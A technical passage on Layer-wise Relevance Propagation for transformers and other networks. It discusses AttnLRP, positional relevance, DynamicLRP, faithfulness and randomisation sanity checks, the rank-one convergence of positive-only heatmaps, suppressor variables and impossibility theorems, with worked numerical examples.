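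$$o_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{z_{i'j}}}$$

Attention computes a weighted sum, much as an ordinary layer does, but its weights depend on the input instead of staying fixed after training. A token can therefore affect the output through its value or by shifting attention between tokens.

Suppose two tokens have values of 5 and 10 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and we want to distribute a relevance of 6. The values receive 4 and 2 if we treat the attention weights as fixed, and the attention weights receive 4 and 2 if we treat the values as fixed. Doing both distributes 12 instead of 6. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the epsilon rule always doubles relevance in this way, apart from the tiny amount that $\varepsilon$ absorbs.

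Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by ten therefore hardly changes the output, so the gradients suggest that the activations together contribute almost nothing. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated that if we measure relevance by multiplying the gradient by the input, the fraction that passes through the layer is $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$, where Var is the variance of the activations and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, this fraction is about one millionth.

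### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants during the explanation. Both operations then become ordinary weighted sums, so the general rule applies. In the example, the two values receive 4 and 2, and the attention weights receive nothing. The method is easy to program. The analyst blocks the gradient through the constant terms, computes the remaining gradient and multiplies it by the input.

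The researchers tested the method by starting with a text made up entirely of placeholders and restoring the real tokens in order of relevance. They used the area under a curve to measure how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, their method scored 0.908, compared with 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.664 for a random order. The improvement was smaller on the IMDB film reviews, from 0.920 to 0.939. Most of the gain came from the normalisation fix, which scored 0.907 on its own on SST-2, compared with 0.855 for the attention fix alone.

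The drawback is that no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the heatmap shows which tokens supplied information but not why the model attended to them. For example, a word in a question may receive too little relevance if it mainly directs attention to the right sentence.

The method's name also does not fully specify the calculation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the ordinary layers between them. An auditor comparing two heatmaps should therefore check the code as well as the method's name.

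### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues keep both routes through attention open. When two quantities are multiplied, each receives half of the relevance. In the example, the values get 2 and 1 and the attention weights also get 2 and 1, for a total of 6. The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the matching scores:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i\sum_k R_{p_k}\Big)$$

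Matching scores of 1.386 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first score receives a relevance of 1.386 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and the second receives 0. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the first token, whose value is 5, would mean less attention to the second, whose value is 10, and would lower the output. A matching score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP again splits its relevance equally between them.

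The attention weights passed on −0.55 of their 3 units of relevance. The rest stayed with a bias term, because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as conserved, but it never reaches the tokens, so the token scores need not sum to the output. They accept this because two earlier methods that forced the softmax to pass on all its relevance were numerically unstable. On the language model LLaMA 2-7B, those methods produced heatmaps that looked like random noise.

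For LLaMA 2-7B, the researchers removed tokens from 4,000 texts, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. A larger area between the two output curves means the relevance scores are more faithful to the model. For two other models, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer to a question about a text.

| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews (area) | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, questions (share) | Flan-T5-XL, questions (share) |
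|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The largest improvement over the simpler rules was on Mixtral, which uses a softmax to route each token to some of its sub-networks. New attention rules alone raised the share from 0.50 to 0.70. Adding better rules for other layers that multiply activations brought it to 0.78, and adding rules for the routing brought it to 0.96. More than half of the gain came from the rules for parts other than attention. The question-answering results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the removal tests because they depend on the assumption that the model relied only on the passage people had marked as the answer.

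*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) disputes that AttnLRP is better than the simpler rules of Ali and colleagues. The researchers removed one token at a time from film reviews and compared the change in the output of BERT, an older language model, with the relevance scores. The simpler rules matched these changes better than AttnLRP did. Blocking relevance through the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. The researchers agree that AttnLRP does better when many tokens are removed in order of relevance, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

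AttnLRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in two ways. AttnLRP assigns the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both matching scores in the earlier example leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance changes from (−0.55, 0) to (−0.95, 0.40). Auditors should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from the score of a single query or key.

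### Relevance for positions

Attention on its own ignores word order, so developers add information about each token's position. Some models add a list of numbers representing the position to the token's embedding. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to token positions. When a model adds a position embedding to the token embedding, they divide relevance between the two in proportion to their values. If a component of the token embedding is 3 and the position adds 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the token and 2 for its position. When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, they assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the position and collect these amounts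 separately in each layer.

They tested the method on LLaMA 3-8B without further training, restoring tokens in order of relevance as Ali and colleagues had done. On multiple-choice questions, the area under the curve rose from 0.365 with AttnLRP to 0.377 with their method. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the area barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.562. Relevance from positions alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly better than AttnLRP.

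The paper also claims a 51% reduction in a measure of error for the small model Tiny-LLaMA. In its results, that figure is for the version that uses only positions. The full method reduced the error by 39%.

Positional relevance could help an auditor find a model that relies on where something appears, like the network that told stars from moons by their location. But the final heatmap combines the token and position scores, so the auditor would need to look at the two separately. The heatmap also includes only the positive parts, so it leaves out evidence against the output.

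### DynamicLRP

AttnLRP's software needs an adapted copy of the code for each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP to avoid this. Deep learning software already records a model's calculation as a computation graph, a network of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of these operations, so it can explain a new type of model without new code if the model uses only those operations.

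LRP needs the values of $a$ and $b$ to split the relevance of $a + b$ between them, but the software stores only what it needs to compute gradients. The slope of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, whatever their values, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$. DynamicLRP therefore postpones this step with a placeholder called a promise. It continues back through the graph until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute the missing ones, then completes the postponed steps.

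Lee and Millan Arias checked DynamicLRP's coverage of 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2-1B, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. It had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' computation graphs. This shows that the program can process these models, but not that its explanations are faithful.

The language tests of faithfulness used two smaller models, RoBERTa-large (335 million parameters) and Flan-T5-large (780 million), which answered questions about a text. The highest-scoring token lay within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, and within the correct answer in 93.7% and 95.1%. The figures for the model's own answer are more useful, because an explanation should account for that answer even when it is wrong. The test is still fairly easy, because the words of the answer are an obvious place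 to find relevance.

On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP with a score of 1.46 on the area between removal curves. This test skipped the softmax, so it is weak evidence of how well DynamicLRP handles full attention.

An auditor should also check how the software treats addition, because transformers add the output of each block to its input. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their approach with a rule that splits relevance among the added terms in proportion to their absolute values. As in the linear model described earlier, this rule can make a term that lowers a result appear to support it.

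### One score at one step

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. An LRP heatmap explains the score of one candidate token at one step.

For example, Achtibat and colleagues gave LLaMA 2-7B a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. The answer so far ended in "8,", and the model correctly predicted "3" as the next token. AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to the correct token in the passage. This heatmap explains only the prediction of "3", and the digits after it would need their own heatmaps.

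The heatmap also doesn't directly show why the model chose "3" over the alternatives. A word might raise the scores of "3" and "4" equally and have no effect on the choice between them. An analyst can explain a choice by starting LRP from the difference between two scores. Ali and colleagues did this with the positive and negative scores of a sentiment classifier.

For answers of several tokens, Achtibat and colleagues added up the heatmaps for each token. The sum is easier to read, but it can hide conflicting evidence. A word with a relevance of 3 for one token and −3 for the next would have a total relevance of 0.

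Chains of reasoning are even harder, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Suppose a model writes three sentences of reasoning about a loan application and then answers "No". If the heatmap for "No" highlights the third sentence, the auditor learns that this sentence supported the answer, but not why the model wrote it. To find out, the auditor would need heatmaps for the tokens in that sentence, which may highlight the first two sentences. The auditor would then have to combine all these heatmaps into an account of the decision.

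LRP can also score the neurons inside a model. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for AttnLRP's software, describes these scores as a by-product of the calculation. Achtibat and colleagues used them to study Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They found a relevant neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. The experiment shows that these neurons can affect the output, but because the researchers changed both at once, it does not show how much the first neuron contributed to "Arctic".

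### Model size and access to weights

The largest language model in these faithfulness tests was Mixtral 8x7B, with its weights compressed to save memory. Bakish and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memory is the main practical limit, because LRP needs the activations from the forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues could not run LRP on a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model with a 4,096-token input using four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, even though they recomputed some activations instead of storing them. Slower methods that remove tokens one at a time did fit in the same memory.

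Researchers have also used AttnLRP outside language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a fast version of it to forecasting transformers and averages the absolute relevance over many samples to estimate how strongly each input affects the forecast. This average summarizes the whole dataset, but it no longer shows whether an input raised or lowered a particular forecast.

LRP needs a language model's weights and activations, as it does for other networks. The models in the tests had published weights. For a model available only through an online service, the developer must either provide access to the weights or run LRP itself. If the developer runs LRP, the auditor also needs a way to check the developer's code and settings.

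## Do LRP scores describe what the network computes?

LRP scores can add up to the output exactly and still misrepresent how the network produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the network computes. They can rarely check this directly, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph. Attribution methods also often contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

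LRP has a mixed record on indirect tests. Its scores do well in tests where researchers delete parts of the input in order of relevance. But under the popular positive-only rule, the heatmaps of a deep network hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. Some other rules avoid or reduce this problem, so an auditor can't judge whether a heatmap is faithful without knowing which rules produced it.

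### Deleting features in order of relevance

Researchers test faithfulness on images much as they do on text, by deleting features in order of relevance. In 2017, Samek, Binder and colleagues published such a test for image classifiers, often called pixel flipping. The tester replaces the most relevant region of a photograph with random values, runs the network again, then does the same with the next most relevant region. Suppose the output starts at 10 and falls to 6, 3 and 1 when the tester follows one heatmap, but to 9, 8 and 4 with another. The first heatmap is better at finding the regions the network depends on. In the 2017 comparison, LRP did better than sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older way of tracing a class score back to the pixels.

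Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran a gentler version on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of each photograph, 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same squares from a blurred copy. Thirty of the larger squares cover about 13% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Several variants of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. Five of the six researchers had co-written the original LRP paper, so they had a stake in the result.

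Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU neuron on the way back, also did well. Its success is a reason for caution, because other experiments have shown that its heatmaps barely change when researchers replace the weights in a network's last layers with random numbers. A photograph in a standard test collection usually shows one kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights this object will probably do well in a deletion test, even if it reveals little about why the network scored one class above another.

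Deletion also creates pictures unlike any the network saw in training. The score may fall because a patch of random pixels is unfamiliar, rather than because the region it replaced was evidence for the class. Blurring the region instead makes the picture less odd, because it keeps the local colours and removes only the texture. Binder and colleagues still concede that such pictures are partly implausible and that different replacements give different measurements.

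The problem is worse for data whose variables are strongly linked. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather variables constrain one another, so changing the temperature at one place without changing the pressure and wind may produce a state that the atmosphere could never be in. They suggest changing whole groups of linked variables together.

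Another remedy is to retrain the network on the altered pictures, so that it has seen images with deleted patches before it is tested on them. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites results in which both Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking under this test. But an auditor wants to know about the original network, and retraining produces a different one, which may learn to use features that the original did not.

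### Tasks with a known answer

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, tests relevance scores without deleting parts of the image. It uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions such as what colour a particular sphere is. The generator records which pixels belong to each object, so a tester can measure how much of the relevance falls on the object the question is about. Unlike photographs with a single object, these scenes can reveal when a method outlines every object regardless of the question, because such a method scores poorly.

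Like AttnLRP's question-answering tests, the benchmark assumes that the network relied on the evidence people would use. If the network used a shortcut instead, a faithful heatmap would highlight the shortcut and score badly. Such benchmarks are therefore most useful for comparing methods on a network that people already have good reason to trust.

### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a network should change if the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps meet this requirement. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after each step. They also randomised each layer on its own, keeping the trained weights in the others. Separately, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised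 more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its heatmaps barely changed, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Some heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. A heatmap can therefore look convincing because it traces the object's outline, whatever the network has learned.

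In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the results for gradient times input depended on how they compared the heatmaps. A bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. An auditor who looks only at the brightness of the pixels may therefore miss that the signs have changed. Adebayo and colleagues did not report results for LRP's rules, but the finding matters for LRP because LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

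### Why positive-only heatmaps lose the class

Sixt and colleagues applied the randomisation test to LRP and related methods. Most of the methods failed it, including LRP with the positive-only rule. The researchers then found a mathematical reason for the failures, which is the strongest objection to LRP so far.

At every layer, LRP passes on relevance in fixed shares. We can write these shares as a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for each neuron in the later layer and one row for each neuron in the earlier layer. If $v$ is the relevance at the output, the scores at the input are

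$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

Changing the class being explained changes only $v$. Under the positive-only rule, the matrices have no negative entries, and each column sums to one. Each multiplication therefore produces a weighted average of a matrix's columns, and these averages lie closer together than the columns do.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The explanation of class A starts with one unit of relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation of class B starts with one unit on the second.

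| Layers passed | Relevance of first neuron, class A | Relevance of first neuron, class B | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

The difference between the two explanations shrinks to three tenths of its size at each layer, so after five layers they are practically the same, although they began at opposite neurons.

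In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, so it has the form $c\,\gamma^T$ and all its columns are multiples of $c$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^T v)\,c$. The scalar $\gamma^T v$ can change the size or sign of the result, but not the pattern $c$. The size makes no visible difference because programs usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them.

Negative shares can prevent this. If we change the first column to (1.5, −0.5), it still sums to one, but the results are no longer averages, so the difference between the classes grows to 1.1 after one layer and 1.21 after two.

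Sixt and colleagues prove the result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approach a limit. The limit must have no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they share no earlier neuron. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the proof shows a tendency, and researchers must measure how far it goes in a particular network. The effect usually develops more slowly in convolutional layers, where each neuron sees only a small patch of the layer before and distant neurons share no inputs. The shares also depend on the activations, so heatmaps still differ from one photograph to the next, but they lose their dependence on the class and on what the later layers do.

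The measurements support the theory. In VGG-16, positive-only heatmaps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. A test on 200 photographs compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity index where identical images score 1. Methods with the rank-one problem scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

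They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated lists of random numbers and passed each back to the input. If the later layers matter, the two results should differ. But in a network of only six layers, the positive-only rule made them nearly parallel, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. Gibaru and Nyiri's later comparison of the two highest-scoring classes in VGG-16 also suggests that the later layers have little effect on the result.

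### Which rules have the problem

The proof covers the positive-only rule and the deep Taylor rules, which also pass back only non-negative shares. It doesn't cover rules that keep negative shares, but some of these behaved the same way in the experiments.

| Rule | Does the proof apply? | What Sixt and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No | No convergence to a single pattern |
| Positive-only and deep Taylor rules | Yes | Strong convergence |
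| Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | No | Convergence in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
| Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | No | Weaker in VGG-16, considerable in ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 near the output, alpha-beta below | Only to positive-only layers | Some effect of later layers in VGG-16, convergence in ResNet-50 |

With large enough $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the heatmaps no longer converge, but they become noisy. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and the proof doesn't apply to it directly because the rule keeps some negative shares for any finite $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, however, the rule approaches the positive-only rule, so a high setting probably carries a similar risk.

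Composites are the usual answer to the objection. VGG-16 ends in several dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before. A composite that uses LRP-0 in these layers, where the network separates the classes, keeps the negative shares. Sixt and colleagues found that such heatmaps changed when they randomised the weights. Whole regions became stronger or weaker, but the details within them stayed much the same. An auditor could use the heatmap to see roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but should not read much into the fine detail.

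The same composite helped less in ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, placed after an average over the whole image. In the backward pass, each location therefore starts with the same gradient, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers then erases most of what distinguishes the classes. Because the experiment used this rule, it doesn't show how well composites with small gamma values work. An auditor can check a composite with little computation by explaining a second class for the same image. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain why the network preferred the first class.

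Another proposal subtracts the heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. The result is more specific to that class, but both heatmaps still have the underlying problem.

A heatmap with this fault may still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features can be enough to predict the diagnosis and the image contains little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these methods show the information a network uses in its decision and do not score each input. On this reading, a heatmap could correctly highlight a watermark even though its values don't measure how much the watermark contributed. This would help explain why such methods have found spurious correlations in practice, as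 the paper notes. But accepting this reading means giving up the claim that relevance divides the output into meaningful shares.

### Faults in the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues reply that researchers have relied too much on randomisation tests when choosing between methods. One fault lies in how the tests measure similarity. The similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used for photographs contains the factor

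$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two heatmaps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the index is also close to zero. The test treats low similarity after randomisation as a good result, so a meaningless heatmap gets almost the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage in this test.

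The other fault is that randomising a network from the top leaves part of its computation intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues calculate how likely random weights are to make a group of weaker activations outweigh a group of stronger ones. If the groups are the same size and the stronger activations are ten times as large, their formula gives a probability of about 3% that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one. The heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure, even though the output changes.

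They found a clear case in ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. They then separated the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the relevance that passed through the randomised layer, and only the latter changed much. In this case the stable heatmap was correct, because most of the computation had stayed the same.

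*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes repairs to the test. One version averages heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods did worse under this version, while the positive-only rule's results hardly changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so noise explains part of the original ranking but apparently not most of it.

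The other version randomises the whole network and measures whether the heatmap becomes more disordered. It sorts the scores into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly across the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives (2.5 − 2.0)/2.0 = 0.25, and a higher value counts as better. No method scored best on every network and dataset. In some settings, the epsilon rule, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM scored slightly lower than heatmaps made of random numbers.

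The repaired tests also have limits. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of the original test and its repaired versions from 0 to 1 by checking whether their results stayed stable under minor changes and reacted to severe ones. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The repaired versions usually scored higher than the original, but often by only one or two hundredths.

Both teams still require an explanation to react to changes in the network. Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, and in the experiments of Hedström and colleagues every method passed, including the positive-only rule. This doesn't contradict the rank-one objection of Sixt and colleagues, which is that positive-only heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers. Randomising the whole network also changes the lower layers, which do affect those heatmaps.

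The faults in the test therefore make it less reliable for ranking methods, but they don't refute the matrix argument. That argument uses no similarity index, and the experiments with random relevance don't randomise any weights. The comparison between classes is more open to dispute, because noise may have lowered the gradient methods' similarity scores. However, noise doesn't explain why the positive-only heatmaps were nearly identical.

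The choice of task can also distort the results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built tasks from pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. They trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same pictures. Each network's heatmaps highlighted the object relevant to its task and differed from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. This suggests that the original results partly reflected the simplicity of the pictures, which contained little to highlight besides one object.

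### Comparing LRP rules on a system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested explanation methods on a system whose true behaviour they could calculate. The Lorenz-63 system is a simple model of moving fluid that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Three numbers describe its state:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

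The system is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting states can grow quickly. A network with three hidden layers, trained to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

They calculated from the equations alone how strongly each future value depends on each present one. They multiplied these slopes by the present values to get a reference with the same mathematical form as gradient times input. They compared the methods at 500 states, with nine scores for each.

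The epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for the positive-only rule. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. Every method except the positive-only rule also closely matched the reference for its own type, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the sizes of the scores.

The equations suggest why the positive-only rule does worse here. In the first one, a higher $y$ pushes $x$ up and a higher $x$ pulls it back down. A method that passes on only positive contributions leaves out one of these two effects. Opposing influences are part of the physics in a forecast, whereas evidence against a class may seem less important for a classifier.

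Higgs and colleagues used the positive-only and gamma rules only in the layer next to the output, and the epsilon rule everywhere else. Their study therefore shows how much a single layer can matter, but it doesn't test the rank-one problem, which builds up over many layers. Their three-input network is also far smaller than the ones auditors usually examine.

The network's explanations agreed least with the physical references in the calm parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong dependencies. In the unstable region, forecasts were worse but the explanations were closer to the equations.

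The references describe the real system, not the network, so a mismatch could mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that it faithfully shows a network that has learned the wrong physics. An unfaithful explanation is more likely for the positive-only rule, since other rules came close to the reference on the same network. Higgs and colleagues favour the second reading for the calm regions. An auditor faces the same ambiguity whenever a heatmap looks wrong to an expert.

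### Features that only cancel noise

A network may also need a feature that has no statistical link to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in their 2014 work on brain recordings.

Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second measures only the noise, $x_2 = d$. The label depends on the signal, which is independent of the noise. The second sensor alone is useless for predicting the label, but the best model subtracts it to recover the signal, $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$.

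If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 5 and 3. LRP-0 gives them scores of 5 and −3, so the second sensor appears to be strong evidence against the output. If the noise is −3 instead, the inputs are −1 and −3 and the scores are −1 and 3. The signal and the output are still 2, but the second sensor now appears to be the only evidence in favour. The positive-only rule would assign the whole output to the second sensor.

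Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature with no statistical link to the label should not count as important. LRP fails by that standard. The usual reply is that LRP explains the model, and the model does use the second sensor. If that sensor failed and sent a zero, the output in the first case would rise from 2 to 5. The scores are faithful to the computation, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the second sensor is statistically related to the label.

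Haufe and colleagues proposed looking at the data as well as the weights. For a linear model with weights $w$, their approach leads to the pattern

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{w^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the matrix of covariances between the inputs. In the example, $w = (1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which correctly shows that only the first sensor carries the signal. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, multiplies the weights by such patterns at every layer. But Sixt and colleagues found that in deep networks its heatmaps also converge towards a single pattern, more slowly than those of the positive-only rule. It also answers a different question from LRP, since it no longer shows that the model would fail without the second sensor.

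Suppressors can cause false alarms in an audit. A model for chest X-rays might use the brightness of an empty corner to correct for differences in exposure. The heatmap would highlight that corner, just as it would if the corner contained a metal token that correlated with the diagnosis. The auditor can check whether the corner's brightness correlates with the diagnosis in the data. If it doesn't, the highlighted corner isn't evidence of a spurious correlation, although the model may still fail on scans from a machine that leaves no empty corner.

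### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim raise a more general objection. They prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

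A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the output for a baseline input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorems also require a fairly rich class of models, but neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

A single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

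$$f(x) = 0.5x, \qquad g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, which has a slope of −1 at that point. An auditor can't tell from the score which model is in use.

Whether LRP has this weakness depends on how it treats the constant −0.5 in $g$. If the constant receives its own share of relevance, LRP-0 gives the feature a score of −1 and the constant 1.5. The feature's score is then not complete, but it correctly shows that the output is falling. If the analyst leaves the constant out of the denominator, the feature receives the full 0.5, which doesn't show that the output is falling. Any other rule that passes all the relevance to the only input also gives it 0.5.

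LRP as a whole does not meet the formal conditions, which require the scores to depend only on the function that a model computes. Many LRP rules can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs. In ReLU networks without constants, LRP-0 is linear and complete relative to a zero input. But these networks are too restricted for the argument, because doubling all their inputs always doubles their output, and the bend in $g$ requires a constant. In such a network, dividing a feature's LRP-0 score by its value gives the exact slope, as long as the value isn't zero.

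The example with $g$ shows that conserving all the relevance can hide the direction of an effect, though the theorems do not prove that LRP is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times on altered inputs can outperform complicated attribution methods when the question is precise enough. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's score can change the income and run the model again.

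## How does SpRAy group predictions by the evidence they rest on?

An auditor who reads heatmaps one at a time can easily miss an artefact. A model can only rely on a watermark in images that have one, and Delzer and Bender note that its heatmaps for the other images may look perfectly reasonable. If the artefact occurs in a fraction $p$ of the samples, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen heatmaps include at least one affected sample is

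$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing an artefact at least once, the auditor needs 14 randomly chosen heatmaps if it is in 20% of the samples, and 299 if it is in 1%. Both figures can apply to the same artefact. If a dataset has twenty classes of equal size, an artefact found only in one class, in 20% of its images, is in 1% of the whole dataset. With a thousand such classes, the auditor would need about 15,000 heatmaps from the whole dataset.

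A person may draw an affected sample without recognising it, because a bright patch in one heatmap may mean nothing and most people would probably need to see several similar ones before suspecting a pattern. For a 95% chance of drawing at least three affected samples, the number of samples needed rises from 14 to 30 in the first case and from 299 to 628 in the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and still missed a fault in their own network that SpRAy later revealed.

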